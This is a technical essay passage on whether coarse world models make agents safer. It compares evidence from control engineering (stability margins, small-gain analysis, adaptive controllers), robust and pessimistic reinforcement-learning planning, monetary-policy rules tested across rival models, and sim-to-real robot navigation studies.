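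A model can become less accurate when the policy changes, even if the task stays the same. Wang, Fan and Huang cite a 2024 analysis by Jinke He and colleagues, which found that MuZero's model was accurate for the kinds of play it had trained on but poor for unfamiliar policies. Lambert and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to correct objective mismatch by concentrating the training data around the best path for balancing the pole. This helped when data were scarce, but performance fell if the data stayed too close to that path, because the model predicted poorly once the pole strayed from it.

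## What does control engineering show about designing from simple models?

Control engineers routinely design controllers from models that leave out much of the real system. These controllers often work well because feedback corrects for many of the model's errors. But feedback that is too strong can turn a small error into growing oscillation. Control theory gives limits on how wrong a model can be before that happens.

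### Feedback, gain and stability margin

Suppose the delivery robot is trying to stay one metre from a wall. At each step it measures how far off it is and steers back by that distance multiplied by a number called the gain. If the robot is 10 cm off and the gain is 1, it steers back by 10 cm, which corrects the error exactly if the wheels do what the model predicts.

If the wheels move the robot 20% further than the model predicts, it overshoots by 2 cm, corrects itself and is 0.4 cm off after the second step. Without feedback, a single correction worked out in advance would have left it 2 cm off. The errors would grow instead of shrinking only if the wheels moved the robot more than twice as far as predicted, and this factor of two is called the loop's gain margin.

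Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose the robot's measurements arrive one step late and the model ignores this. With a gain of 1, the robot's offset goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and 10 cm, and it swings from side to side forever. With a gain of 0.3, the robot is less than 1 cm off after five steps. So a model that ignores the delay is good enough for a controller with a low gain but not for one with a high gain.

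The phase margin measures how much extra delay a loop can take before it becomes unstable. A full swing is 360°, so a loop that swings once a second and has a phase margin of 30° can take an extra delay of a twelfth of a second. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2019) writes that feedback can make good systems from bad components, but that it can also cause instability and feed measurement noise into the system.

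### Two models that look alike, and one that looks hopeless

Gevers's *Modelling, Identification and Control* presents two principles that Robert Skelton published in 1989. The first is that an arbitrarily small modelling error can lead to arbitrarily bad performance under feedback, more readily so when the designer wants higher performance. The second is that a larger error without feedback doesn't necessarily mean a larger error with it.

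His examples use formulas in which s stands for the rate of change. The formula 1/(s+1) describes a simple lag, such as a motor getting up to speed. Under a constant command of 1, the output covers about 63% of the remaining distance to 1 each second. Multiplying by 1/(0.1s+1) adds a second lag that is ten times faster, perhaps from the motor's electronics. 1/s describes a system whose output keeps rising as long as the command lasts.

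Gevers plots how these systems respond but gives few numbers. The table below lists values calculated from the same formulas, with a target of 1 and a controller that multiplies the remaining error by the gain. The third row extends his examples by adding another lag identical to the fast one.

| System | Without feedback | Gain of 1 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(s+1) | Levels off at 1 | Settles at 0.50 | Settles at 0.99 |
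| 1/((s+1)(0.1s+1)) | Never more than 0.08 from the first row | Settles at 0.50 | Peaks at 1.56, then settles at 0.99 |
| 1/((s+1)(0.1s+1)²) | Never more than 0.15 from the first row | Settles at 0.50 | Unstable |
| 1/s | Rises without limit | Settles at 1.00 | Settles at 1.00 |

The first two systems are hard to tell apart without feedback, or with feedback at a gain of 1. At a gain of 100, the first moves smoothly to its target, while the second overshoots its final value by about 58% and swings about five times a second before settling. In the third system, any gain above about 24 makes the swings grow until something breaks.

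Overshoot can be dangerous even if the loop is stable. If the robot's target is one metre ahead and the staircase begins half a metre beyond it, a peak of 1.56 metres takes the robot over the edge, even though it would have settled almost exactly on the target a second later.

The last row illustrates the second principle. Without feedback, 1/s is a poor model of 1/(s+1), because its output rises forever while the real output levels off. With feedback at a gain of 100, their responses never differ by more than 1%, because strong feedback makes the output follow the target so closely that the system's own slow behaviour hardly matters. At a gain of 1, the crude model fails badly, predicting an output of 1.00 when the real one is 0.50.

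Raising the gain makes errors in a model's slow behaviour matter less and errors in its fast behaviour matter more. So 1/s is a poor model of this system for gentle control but a good one for forceful control, and the reverse is true of a model that leaves out the fast lag. An engineer therefore cannot measure how good either model is before choosing the controller.

### The small-gain condition

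Engineers can calculate in advance how much error a control loop will tolerate. They treat each signal as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations and work out how strongly the loop responds at each frequency. The loop gain, L, is the combined effect of the controller and the model on an oscillation at a given frequency. L is a complex number because it describes both how much the oscillation's size changes and how much it is delayed.

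Let Δ be the model's relative error at a given frequency, so the real system responds 1 + Δ times as strongly as the model. Some of the real output is then an extra signal that the model doesn't predict. The extra signal travels round the loop and returns multiplied by Δ × L/(1+L). If it comes back smaller every time, it dies away. The loop is therefore stable if, at every frequency,

|Δ| < |1 + L| / |L|

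This is the small-gain condition. It applies when the loop is stable with the model and the error introduces no instability. It uses only the size of the error, so an engineer doesn't have to know what the model leaves out. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, trace this idea to the engineer George Zames, who suggested in 1966 that coarse information about a system might be enough to assess its behaviour.

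The condition gives these limits:

| Size of the loop gain at a frequency | Model error that the loop tolerates there |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | At least 900% |
| 1, with a phase margin of 60° | 100% |
| 1, with a phase margin of 30° | 52% |
| 1, with a phase margin of 10° | 17% |
| 10 | At least 90% |

At frequencies where the controller acts weakly, the model can be wrong by a factor of several. Where the controller acts more strongly, the loop tolerates less error, about 100% when the loop gain is very large. With strong feedback, the model must therefore get the direction of the response right, but it can be quite wrong about the size. Model error is most dangerous at frequencies where the loop gain is about 1, because a loop with a small phase margin tolerates very little error there.

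Most models are more accurate at low frequencies than at high ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* explain that engineers may leave out fast effects because measuring them isn't worth the effort for the performance they want, or may omit them even when they understand them. In an example from Johansson's lectures at the Swedish university KTH, the relative error is about 33% at low frequencies and 525% at high ones. To satisfy the condition at high frequencies, |L|/|1+L| has to be below about 0.19. Johansson compares two controller settings, and only one meets the condition.

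In the third system in the earlier table, the error from leaving out both fast lags passes 100% at about 1.1 swings per second and peaks at 115% at about 2.3. A controller with the same gain at every frequency pushes too hard there. The small-gain condition allows a gain of just under 24.2, which is almost exactly the true limit. (The condition is often much more cautious, because it assumes that the error arrives with the worst possible timing.)

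A better controller can use the same simple model, 1/(s+1). Suppose the command is twice the current error plus twice the error accumulated since the start. Slow errors build up and get a strong correction, while fast swings mostly cancel out. At the frequency where the model is most wrong, this loop tolerates a model error of about 700%. The real system overshoots its target by about 1% and then settles exactly on it, and the controller could respond ten times as strongly before the loop became unstable. With a constant gain of 24, the output would settle 4% short of the target and the loop would be almost unstable.

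A simple model is therefore safe to use when feedback is strong only where the model is accurate and gentle elsewhere. The gentler controller is slower, taking about half a second to cover most of the distance to the target. A controller with a gain of 100 would take a hundredth of a second if the simple model were exactly right.

Some systems can't be controlled gently. A robot balancing on two wheels has to correct a tilt faster than it falls, so its controller has to push hard at that speed and its model has to be accurate there. Changing the controller's gain also can't get a robot out of a dead end.

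### Controllers that are optimal for their model

In the 1960s and early 1970s, many control theorists focused on finding the best controller for a given model. The standard method describes the system with linear equations and minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. Safonov and Fan recount that by 1975 the results on realistic problems were disappointing. In one classified study, a controller designed this way made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

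How well such a controller tolerates errors in its model depends on what it can measure. If it measures every state variable, such as the robot's position and speed, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable when each motor responds half as strongly as the model predicts, or more strongly by any factor. This holds even if all the motors differ from the model at once. The loop also stays stable if each motor instead has up to 60° of extra phase lag.

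Engineers still use this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares ways to suppress wing rock, an unwanted rolling motion in aircraft. Another method matched the optimal controller's margins in the case studied, but the optimal controller's margins at the control inputs hold at every flight condition engineers design it for.

The guarantee covers errors in how strongly or how promptly the system responds to commands, and assumes that the rest of the model is right. For the model 1/(s+1), any gain is safe, but if the real system has two small lags that the model leaves out, the gain must stay below 24.

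Most robots can't measure every variable, so they estimate the missing ones with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's predictions with noisy measurements. In 1978 John Doyle showed that an optimal controller that uses these estimates has no guaranteed margin for error in the model.

Doyle's proof is an example with only two state variables. The model has the right form, and the only mistake is in how strongly the system responds to commands. The loop becomes unstable if the real response exceeds the model's by a factor of more than

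1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbances. When both are close to zero, the system can respond about 6% more strongly than the model before the loop becomes unstable, but that margin falls to less than 0.1% when both are 1,000. A designer who wants quick control and prepares for large disturbances therefore gets the most fragile loop.

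The weakness comes from using the same model twice. The filter estimates the missing variable partly by predicting the effect of the controller's latest commands. If the system responds more strongly than the model does, the estimate will be wrong, and the controller will base its next command on it.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version of Doyle's example to examine the robustness of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The optimal controller has a phase margin of 0.07° and stays stable only if the system responds between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times as strongly as the model predicts. The model is about as simple and accurate as a model can be, but neither quality gives the controller a useful margin.

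*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that, for any particular problem that meets its conditions, the loop stays stable if the model's errors are small enough. This is compatible with Doyle's result because how small the errors must be depends on the problem, and no fixed percentage works for every problem.

Some engineers doubt that the problem arises often. Industry widely uses model predictive control with estimated states, which can amount to the same kind of controller, yet there is little discussion of tiny margins. Doyle's example also assumes that a single disturbance affects both state variables equally. If the designer instead assumes very large disturbances that enter only where the commands do, the same system tolerates responses from about 0.47 to 167 times the model's. This adjustment, called loop transfer recovery, can restore much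 of the full-state margin.

The problem still arises, though. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated controllers for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. They looked for controllers that kept the mirrors steady while adding the least noise to the observations. All the optimal ones had phase margins below 10°, but engineers usually want at least 30°. The instrument drifts as it runs, so a real loop with such a small margin could become unstable.

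The designers solved the problem by limiting how much the loop could amplify a signal at any frequency, then minimising noise within that limit. The resulting controllers looked much like the ones LIGO's engineers tune by hand. In this case the model stayed the same, and the safety came from the requirements the designers set for the controller.

### Deciding what to leave out

A compact-disc player uses two control loops to follow the track, one that moves the laser across the disc and one that focuses it. Gevers reports that a full model of the mechanism would need about 150 state variables. Engineers instead fitted a model with 16 state variables to 2,000 measurements taken while the player ran under feedback. The controller they designed from this model performed very well.

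The usual design methods produce a controller about as complex as the model, and Gevers considers a controller of order 150 practically useless. The example shows that a coarse model, which yields a much simpler controller, can be good enough. It doesn't show that the coarse model was safer, since nobody reported comparing the two controllers in tests.

Bendotti, Codrons and colleagues (1998), in *Control Oriented Low Order Modelling of a Complex PWR Plant*, made a more direct comparison. They started from a model of order 42 of a French nuclear power plant running at 95% power, and produced simpler models in three ways. The first cut the model down to match the plant's behaviour without feedback. The second cut it down to match the plant's behaviour under its existing controllers. The third fitted a new model to simulated recordings made under feedback. They then designed a controller from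 each simple model and tested it on the full one:

| How they obtained the simple model | Order | Result on the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Cut down to match behaviour without feedback | 7 | Unstable |
| Cut down to match behaviour without feedback | 12 | Good |
| Cut down to match behaviour under feedback | 7 | Good |
| Cut down to match behaviour under feedback | 4 | Reasonable |
| Fitted to recordings made under feedback | 7 | Good |

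Three of these models have the same order, and one of them makes the plant unstable. A model of order 4 works because it keeps the behaviour that matters under feedback. A model's order is therefore a poor guide to its safety, which depends mainly on which details the designer keeps, as with the grid world and the fisheries in the previous section.

The details that matter in a model depend on the controller, but engineers need the model to design the controller. They usually run the current controller, fit a model to the results, design a better controller from that model, and repeat. Ross and Bagnell's reinforcement learning method follows a similar loop, collecting data under the current policy.

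Alternating between modeling and controller design is risky because each new controller causes a distribution shift. Gevers notes that the procedure doesn't always lead to the best controller the model allows, and can lead to one that makes the real system unstable. Gevers adds in *Identification and Validation for Robust Control* that better performance may come with smaller stability margins. Researchers therefore limit how far each new controller may differ from the last. Some also design each controller for the worst case among all the models that fit the data.

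### A controller that adjusts its own gains

An adaptive controller changes its gains while it runs to make the system behave like a chosen reference model. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable if the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examines what happens when the real system has fast behaviour that the designer's model omits.

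Their design assumed a simple lag, in this case 2/(s+1). The simulated system also had a fast, well-damped part that settles about 15 times as quickly, which many engineers would leave out. They ran the same adaptive controller with different targets and disturbances:

| Target | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swings 2.6 times a second | None | Unstable |
| Swings 1.3 times a second | None | No instability seen |
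| Constant | Swings 2.6 times a second | Unstable |
| Constant | Swings 1.3 times a second | Gains drift, then unstable |
| Zero | Constant | Seems to settle for a long time, then unstable |

At 2.6 swings per second, the simple lag and the fast part each delay the response by about a quarter of a cycle. Together they delay it by half a cycle, so each correction makes the next swing larger. The target in the first row also included a small constant part, and the target's large swings made the failure happen sooner.

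The slow drift in the last two rows has a different cause. The controller changes each gain in proportion to the error times a measured signal. A persistent disturbance appears in both, so their product doesn't average to zero and the gain keeps moving in one direction. The output may still look normal for hundreds of seconds. Weaker disturbances only postpone the failure. Halving the part of the disturbance that gets past the controller makes the drift take about four times as long.

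Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the published algorithms were likely to become unstable on real equipment, because every physical system has unavoidable disturbances and fast behaviour that its model omits. Their simulations don't show that the simple model was unsafe in itself. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and a calculation from their formulas shows that the loop would stay stable at a fixed gain of up to about 17, which is 26 times the starting value. But the design was based on a model in which no feedback gain is too high, so nothing in the design stopped the gain from passing 17.

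Karl Johan Åström offered another explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant target provides enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of gains therefore fit the observations equally well, and small disturbances push the controller through these pairs until it reaches one that makes the system unstable. He recommended making the target swing widely and slowly, or switching off the adaptation when the signals carry too little information. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that more informative signals can help, but warned that they may do so only when modelling errors are very small. Later researchers built safeguards into adaptive controllers, and one such controller remained stable in flight tests based on this example.

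An AI agent that keeps refitting a coarse world model while it works could drift in a similar way. If the delivery robot spends weeks driving straight down a quiet corridor, its recordings contain almost no information about sharp turns. Noise could then gradually shift the model's predictions for those turns, with no visible effect on the robot's driving until it had to swerve.

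## Does the protection come from simplicity or from allowing for error?

The designers of LIGO's mirror controllers made them safer without changing the model, which suggests another explanation for results that people credit to simple models. The protection may come from explicitly allowing for the model's errors, which designers can do with a detailed model and may fail to do with a simple one. The most useful evidence comes from cases where either the model's complexity or the allowance for error changes, but not both.

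### Planning for the worst case in a set

Robust planning replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set, and looks for the policy whose worst result over that set is best:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} V(π, P)

V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π if P is the true transition model, and 𝒫 is the set.

Suppose the delivery robot has made 3,000 trips along the edge of the stairs and fallen three times. The estimated fall rate is 1 in 1,000, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. If the wall route has no falls, the two routes are worth:

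| | Fall rate of 1 in 1,000 (the estimate) | Fall rate of 1 in 340 (the worst in the set) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge route | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| Wall route | 0.843 | 0.843 |

An ordinary planner takes the edge route and a robust planner takes the wall route. The robust planner does 0.007 worse per trip than the ordinary planner if the estimate is right, but if the worst case is right, it does 0.013 better and avoids about three falls in every 1,000 trips. The allowance for error shrinks as data accumulate. After 30,000 trips with 30 falls, the estimate is the same but the top of the interval is only about 1 in 700, so the robust planner takes the edge route too.

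A set that is too large makes the robot useless. If the engineers allow for a fall rate of up to 10% on every route, including the one along the wall, the best delivery is worth −0.16 in the worst case. Staying at the charging point is worth zero, so the robot never leaves it.

With many states, a planner can't compare whole policies one by one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, shows when it can work backwards one step at a time instead, using

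V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This is the usual planning calculation, except that it assumes the worst case at every step. It gives the right answer if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the worst case for one state and action doesn't restrict the worst case for any other. That assumption can be too pessimistic. Suppose a cleaner has waxed one of ten tiles along the edge, nobody knows which, and the waxed tile carries a 1% risk of a fall. Crossing all ten tiles therefore carries a 1% risk. A rectangular set allows every tile to be waxed at once, so the planner calculates a risk of 9.6%.

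Nilim and El Ghaoui independently obtained similar results in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and concluded that robustness requires practically no extra computation. Iyengar's timings were less favourable. One standard method took about twice as long as ordinary planning with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000, though he hadn't optimised the code.

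Nilim and El Ghaoui also warn that poorly chosen sets, such as a separate range for each probability, can produce very conservative policies. They prefer sets based on relative entropy, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The order of p and q matters a good deal for safety. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips without a fall, so the estimate q gives falls a probability of zero. D(p‖q) is then infinite for any p that allows a fall, so any finite limit on D(p‖q) excludes every such p. If the engineers limit D(q‖p) instead, a 95% set still allows a fall rate of up to about 1 in 520. But no choice of set helps if the model has no state that represents a fall.

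Iyengar tested robust planning on random problems in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty to continue. With a 95% confidence set, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated model was exactly right. Its worst-case value within the set was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. Both policies came from the same estimated model, with 100 or 200 states, so a simpler model can't explain the difference. Iyengar suggests that the robust policy differed from the ordinary one in only a few critical states. The worst-case values are calculated, though, and the protection holds only if the true model lies inside the set.

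### Ensembles and pessimism

Neural-network world models rarely come with a ready-made uncertainty set. Engineers often use an ensemble instead, which is a group of models that they train separately on the same recordings. Each network starts from different random weights and usually sees a different random sample of the data. For a given state and action, every network predicts what comes next, and the spread of the predictions shows how little the data settle the question. The agent then plans or practises with the reward

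r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − αU(s, a)

where U is the disagreement and α sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose five models predict how far the robot will drift sideways in one step. In the middle of the corridor, they predict 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 cm, a standard deviation of 0.14 cm. At the edge of the stairs, they predict 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm, a standard deviation of 2.8 cm. If α is 0.01 per centimetre, the penalty for a single step at the edge is 0.028, which is more than the robot gains by taking the shorter route along the edge. If α is too high, the robot doesn't move at all, as with a large uncertainty set.

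Two methods from 2020 popularized this approach for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward. MOReL ends a simulated run with a large penalty as soon as its models disagree by more than a set amount.

*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a pessimistic agent goes on to collect its own data. The agent avoids situations its model predicts badly, so it never gathers the data that would improve the model there. This does no harm until a disturbance pushes the agent off its usual path. The paper shows that if the disturbance makes the agent visit certain situations up to 100 times as often as normal, its average model error can be up to 100 times as large. If the agent normally never visits those situations, the error can rise to the maximum possible.

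Their remedy uses two policies. The main policy imitates an expert and is penalised for disagreement. The explorer is rewarded for disagreement, but only where the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour within a few steps. In a 500-step training episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps and the main policy for 350. Only the main policy runs after training. Across eight simulated tasks of movement, navigation and handling objects, Chen and colleagues report better imitation and greater robustness for the same amount of real interaction. However, whether recovery is possible is predicted with the learned model, so a shared error could send the explorer somewhere it can't recover from, and engineers would need another safeguard in a building with a staircase.

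Shared errors are the main weakness of ensembles. Disagreement measures how much the models vary with the data, so it can miss an error they all share. For example, the coarse model gives all ten doors the same opening rate. With 400 tries per door, several copies of this model, each fitted to a different sample of the tries, would typically differ by less than one percentage point. Yet their typical error for any one door is five points, as before. If someone replaced the locks, their estimates would still be close to each other. Making a model simpler can therefore weaken this kind of allowance for error, because it reduces disagreement faster than it reduces error.

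Chen and colleagues' penalty can also miss rare events, because it is based on the spread in the models' average predictions. If one model puts the chance of a three-metre fall at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 1,000, the average heights they predict differ by only 3 mm. The penalty would be tiny, even though planning with each model would lead to a different route.

### Trusting the estimate in linear control

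The benefits of allowing for error don't always outweigh the drawbacks. For linear systems with quadratic costs, control theorists have compared controllers that treat the estimated model as true with controllers that allow for a range of models.

Suppose a robot follows a line on the floor. If it doesn't steer, its offset from the line at the next step is *a* times its present offset, plus a random bump. The designer estimates that *a* is 1 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. If the designer trusts the estimate, the best controller steers back by 62% of the offset at each step. The controller with the best worst case over the whole range steers back by 100%. Their average costs, with squared offset and squared steering weighted equally, are:

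| True value of *a* | Trusting controller | Robust controller | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 1.1 | 1.80 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| 1.2 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 6.22 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| 1.7 | Unstable | 3.92 | 3.20 |

The trusting controller is better while the error in *a* is below about 0.2. Performance barely changes near the best setting, so a slightly wrong controller does almost as well as the best one. With larger errors, the trusting controller gets worse quickly, and from about 1.62 upwards it is unstable. The robust controller steers harder here because offsets could grow faster than the model predicts.

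*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, by Mania and colleagues, proves a general version of the first half of this pattern. Once the model's error is small enough, the trusting controller's loss is at most proportional to the square of the error. The earlier *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), by Dean and colleagues, estimates the system from experiments, bounds the estimate's error, and designs a robust controller that works for every system within that bound. This controller's loss is guaranteed only to be at most proportional to the error itself, but the guarantee also covers models with larger errors.

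Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the error and the limit on the robust controller's loss tenfold, and the limit on the trusting controller's loss a hundredfold. With plenty of data from the right system, a designer can reasonably trust the estimate. With little data, or after a change in the system, allowing for error may keep the loop stable. Both controllers in the table use a model with a single unknown number, so the model's simplicity doesn't determine which is safer.

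### Setting interest rates when economists disagree

Central banks change a short-term interest rate to keep inflation steady and output near its sustainable level. Economists disagree about how the economy responds, so some test rules for setting the rate in several rival models.

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, did this with four models of the US economy, some with more than 100 equations. Their preferred rule changes the interest rate in response only to inflation over the past year and the output gap, the difference between actual and sustainable output. They tuned two versions of this rule to the Federal Reserve staff's model, then ran them in the other three. In each, the two versions balanced steady inflation and steady output nearly as well as the best similarly simple rule could with equally variable interest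 rates.

Levin and colleagues also tested rules with 8 or 12 adjustable numbers, tuned to a different one of the four models. Even in that model, the extra numbers helped only slightly. In one of the other three models, these rules did much worse than the best simple rules, but in the remaining two they came fairly close. Levin and colleagues write in their abstract that complicated rules "typically perform poorly in the other models", which is stronger than these results support. The comparison does favour simple rules, but simple rules tuned to a very detailed model also worked well in other models, so the study is not evidence for simple world models.

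All four models also assume that people anticipate what the central bank will do. Levin and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, chose three models that differ more deeply. In one, today's inflation and output depend on what people expect. In another, they depend only on the past. The third mixes the two. Levin and Williams tuned a rule with three adjustable numbers to each model, and then tuned one to the average result across all three. The table gives the results for a central bank that cares equally about steady inflation and steady output, and half as much about avoiding abrupt changes in the interest rate. Each figure shows how much worse the rule did than the best possible policy for that economy:

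| Rule tuned to | Forward-looking economy | Mixed economy | Backward-looking economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| Mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| All three models | 26% | 15% | 12% |

The simplicity of the rules doesn't explain the results, because all four are equally simple, yet one makes an economy unstable and another works acceptably in all three economies. (Levin and Williams consider 25% or even 50% satisfactory, and much more than 100% unacceptable.) The simplicity of the model doesn't explain the results either. The forward-looking and backward-looking models have two main equations each, but a rule tuned to the backward-looking model works far better in other models than a rule tuned to the forward-looking one.

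The unstable rule sets the interest rate partly by multiplying the previous rate by 1.5. That works if people expect the rate to keep rising and cut their spending straight away. If they base their expectations only on the past, the increases build on one another and the economy swings out of control.

Levin and Williams also varied the number of adjustable parameters in the rule tuned to all three models. With three parameters, the rule did 17% worse than the best policies on average. Doubling the number to six did no harm, as the gap stayed at 17%, but cutting it to two widened the gap to 30%.

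An allowance for error can fail if it covers the wrong errors. Levin and Williams discuss rules that the economist Marc Giannoni designed to withstand errors in the forward-looking model's parameters, but not in the form of its equations. These rules make the interest rate depend even more on its previous value, so they too are unstable in the backward-looking economy.

Planning for the worst of the three models put most of the weight on the mixed economy, because losses there are high under any rule. In the backward-looking economy, the resulting rule did 89% worse than the best policy, while the rule tuned to the average did 12% worse.

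If the central bank cares about inflation and abrupt rate changes but not about output, no simple rule does well in all three economies. Even the rules tuned to the average are 57% to 75% worse than the best policies. In the backward-looking economy, the bank can control inflation only through output, so its rule must respond strongly to the output gap. In the other two, the best response to the output gap is close to zero. A compromise rule can work only if each economy still does reasonably well under a rule somewhat different from its own best one.

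Levin and Williams also tested the rules tuned to all three models in five other models. With the same priorities as in the table, the results were between 5% and 52% worse than the best policies. This is better evidence than the results from the original three models, because the rules weren't tuned to these five. But all five include some forward-looking behaviour, so they may be an easier test than a purely backward-looking model.

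### Policies that use few bits

The best evidence that simplicity helps by itself comes from compression. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, trained agents that pay for the information they use. The agent turns each observation into a short code and tries to predict the next code from the present one and its action. It then receives the reward

r̃ = r − λ log( φ(z′ | s′) / m(z′ | z, a) )

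Here z is the present code and z′ the next one. φ is the probability of the next code once the agent sees the new state s′, m is the probability it had predicted, and λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for using information. If the agent predicted the code correctly, looking at the new state gives it almost no information. A code it had given a 1 in 2 chance uses one bit, and a code it had given a 1 in 1,000 chance uses about ten bits.

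These agents earned up to five times as much reward as agents trained with a standard compression method. They were also more robust and adapted better to new tasks. A delivery robot trained this way might learn to ignore posters on the wall, so new ones wouldn't affect its behavior.

But the robot could also save bits by staying in the middle of the corridor, where it can predict what it will see. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as intended, because it keeps the policy away from states where the model is inaccurate. Penalizing surprises is close to penalizing uncertainty, so their results reflect both compression and a form of pessimism. They don't show how much of the benefit would remain if the agent ignored detail but wasn't penalized for poor predictions.

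### How much each explanation accounts for

Allowing for error explains more of the protection in these studies than simplicity does. Robust planning improved the worst case without simplifying the model, and interest-rate rules with three or more adjustable parameters became safer when economists tuned them to several models. None of the studies tested both a coarse and a detailed world model with and without the same allowance for error, which would give a much clearer answer.

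Simplicity still helps when data are scarce, because it can reduce the allowance needed for error. If a door has opened three times in four tries, the 95% confidence interval for its opening rate runs from 19% to 99%, and a robust planner would have to treat the door as probably stuck. If all ten doors together have opened 28 times in 40 tries, the interval for their average rate runs from about 53% to 83%, which is narrow enough for the planner to use. But that interval doesn't measure how much the doors differ. The designer has to add a separate allowance for those differences and can't use the coarse model to decide how large it should be.

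## Which models hold up when conditions change?

Researchers have rarely compared how many accidents occur with coarse and detailed world models under the same change in conditions. The closest tests moved robots from a simulator into a real building, tested self-driving software in unusual traffic, or altered the images given to a learned world model. Simple models did well in several of these tests, but the systems being compared usually differed in other ways too.

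### Practising without physics

A robot that learns in a simulator faces a distribution shift when it enters a real building. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found that their four-legged robots navigated better after training in a less realistic simulator, although engineers usually try to reduce the shift by making the simulator more realistic.

The robot had to reach a point up to 30 metres away in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and a sensor that tracked its own movement. Once a second, the policy chose how fast to move forwards, move sideways and turn. In the detailed simulation, a controller converted each command into forces at the leg joints, and a physics engine calculated the motion 240 times a second. The simple simulation had no leg forces or friction. It moved the robot directly to wherever the command would take it, or left it in place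 if it would have hit something. Both simulations used the same task, policy design and learning method.

Truong and colleagues then tested the policies on a real Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, in a furnished office lobby that wasn't in the training data. They trained three policies under each set of conditions and ran each on the same five routes, so each row covers 15 real runs. Habitat and iGibson are simulators, and a near-collision means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

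| Training | Success in a simulated copy of the lobby | Success in the real lobby | Actions per real run | Near-collisions per real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, with physics | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
| iGibson, with physics | 20% | 67% | 77 | 13 |
| Habitat, no physics | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3.1 |
| Habitat, no physics, random errors added | 80% | 100% | 23 | 2.8 |

This is one of the few studies that measure safety. Part of the difference in near-collisions comes from the length of the runs, because the policies trained with physics often got stuck beside furniture. The rates for the first three rows are about 38, 17 and 12 near-collisions per 100 actions. Spot's built-in collision avoidance stayed on and stepped in at 10 cm, so we can't tell from this test how often each policy would have crashed. Even with 15 successes out of 15, the true failure rate could be as high as about one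 in five.

The researchers attribute the result to speed and to overfitting to the simulator. A simulated robot completed 500 million practice steps in three days without physics but only 50 million in seven days with it, so the simple simulation ran about 23 times as fast. As evidence of overfitting, a policy for a smaller robot, trained with physics in Habitat, succeeded 49.8% of the time there but only 22.3% of the time in iGibson, although both programs use the same physics engine. On the real Spot, the policies trained with physics gave slow commands, probably because the simulated legs, unlike the real ones, became unstable at higher speeds.

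It is hard to tell how much each reason contributes. Habitat runs more than ten times as fast as iGibson, so the iGibson policies had less practice. Yet among the policies trained with physics, the iGibson ones did better on the real robot, with 10 successes to 6. This suggests that speed is not the whole explanation, though the difference could be luck.

The detailed simulation also may not have been more accurate than the simple one. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish Spot's leg controller, so the researchers had to simulate a different controller, which followed commands poorly on some of the robots. The simple simulation assumed that the robot goes where the policy sends it, and Spot's own controller makes that nearly true. The simple simulation could well have been better at predicting where Spot would be one second later. Its success in this experiment therefore may not be evidence that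 a simple model can beat a more accurate one.

The last row of the table shows results for the simple model with an allowance for error. The researchers measured how much Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed in 6,000 trials, then added random errors of that size during training. The robot took slightly more direct routes and had slightly fewer near-collisions, but success in the simulated lobby fell from 93% to 80%.

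### A robot that needed some physics

A later study, *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024), found that leaving out a wheeled robot's motion did harm. The researchers wanted the robot to keep moving while it decided what to do next. By the time it acts on a camera image, it has moved from where it took the image, so its policy has to anticipate the movement.

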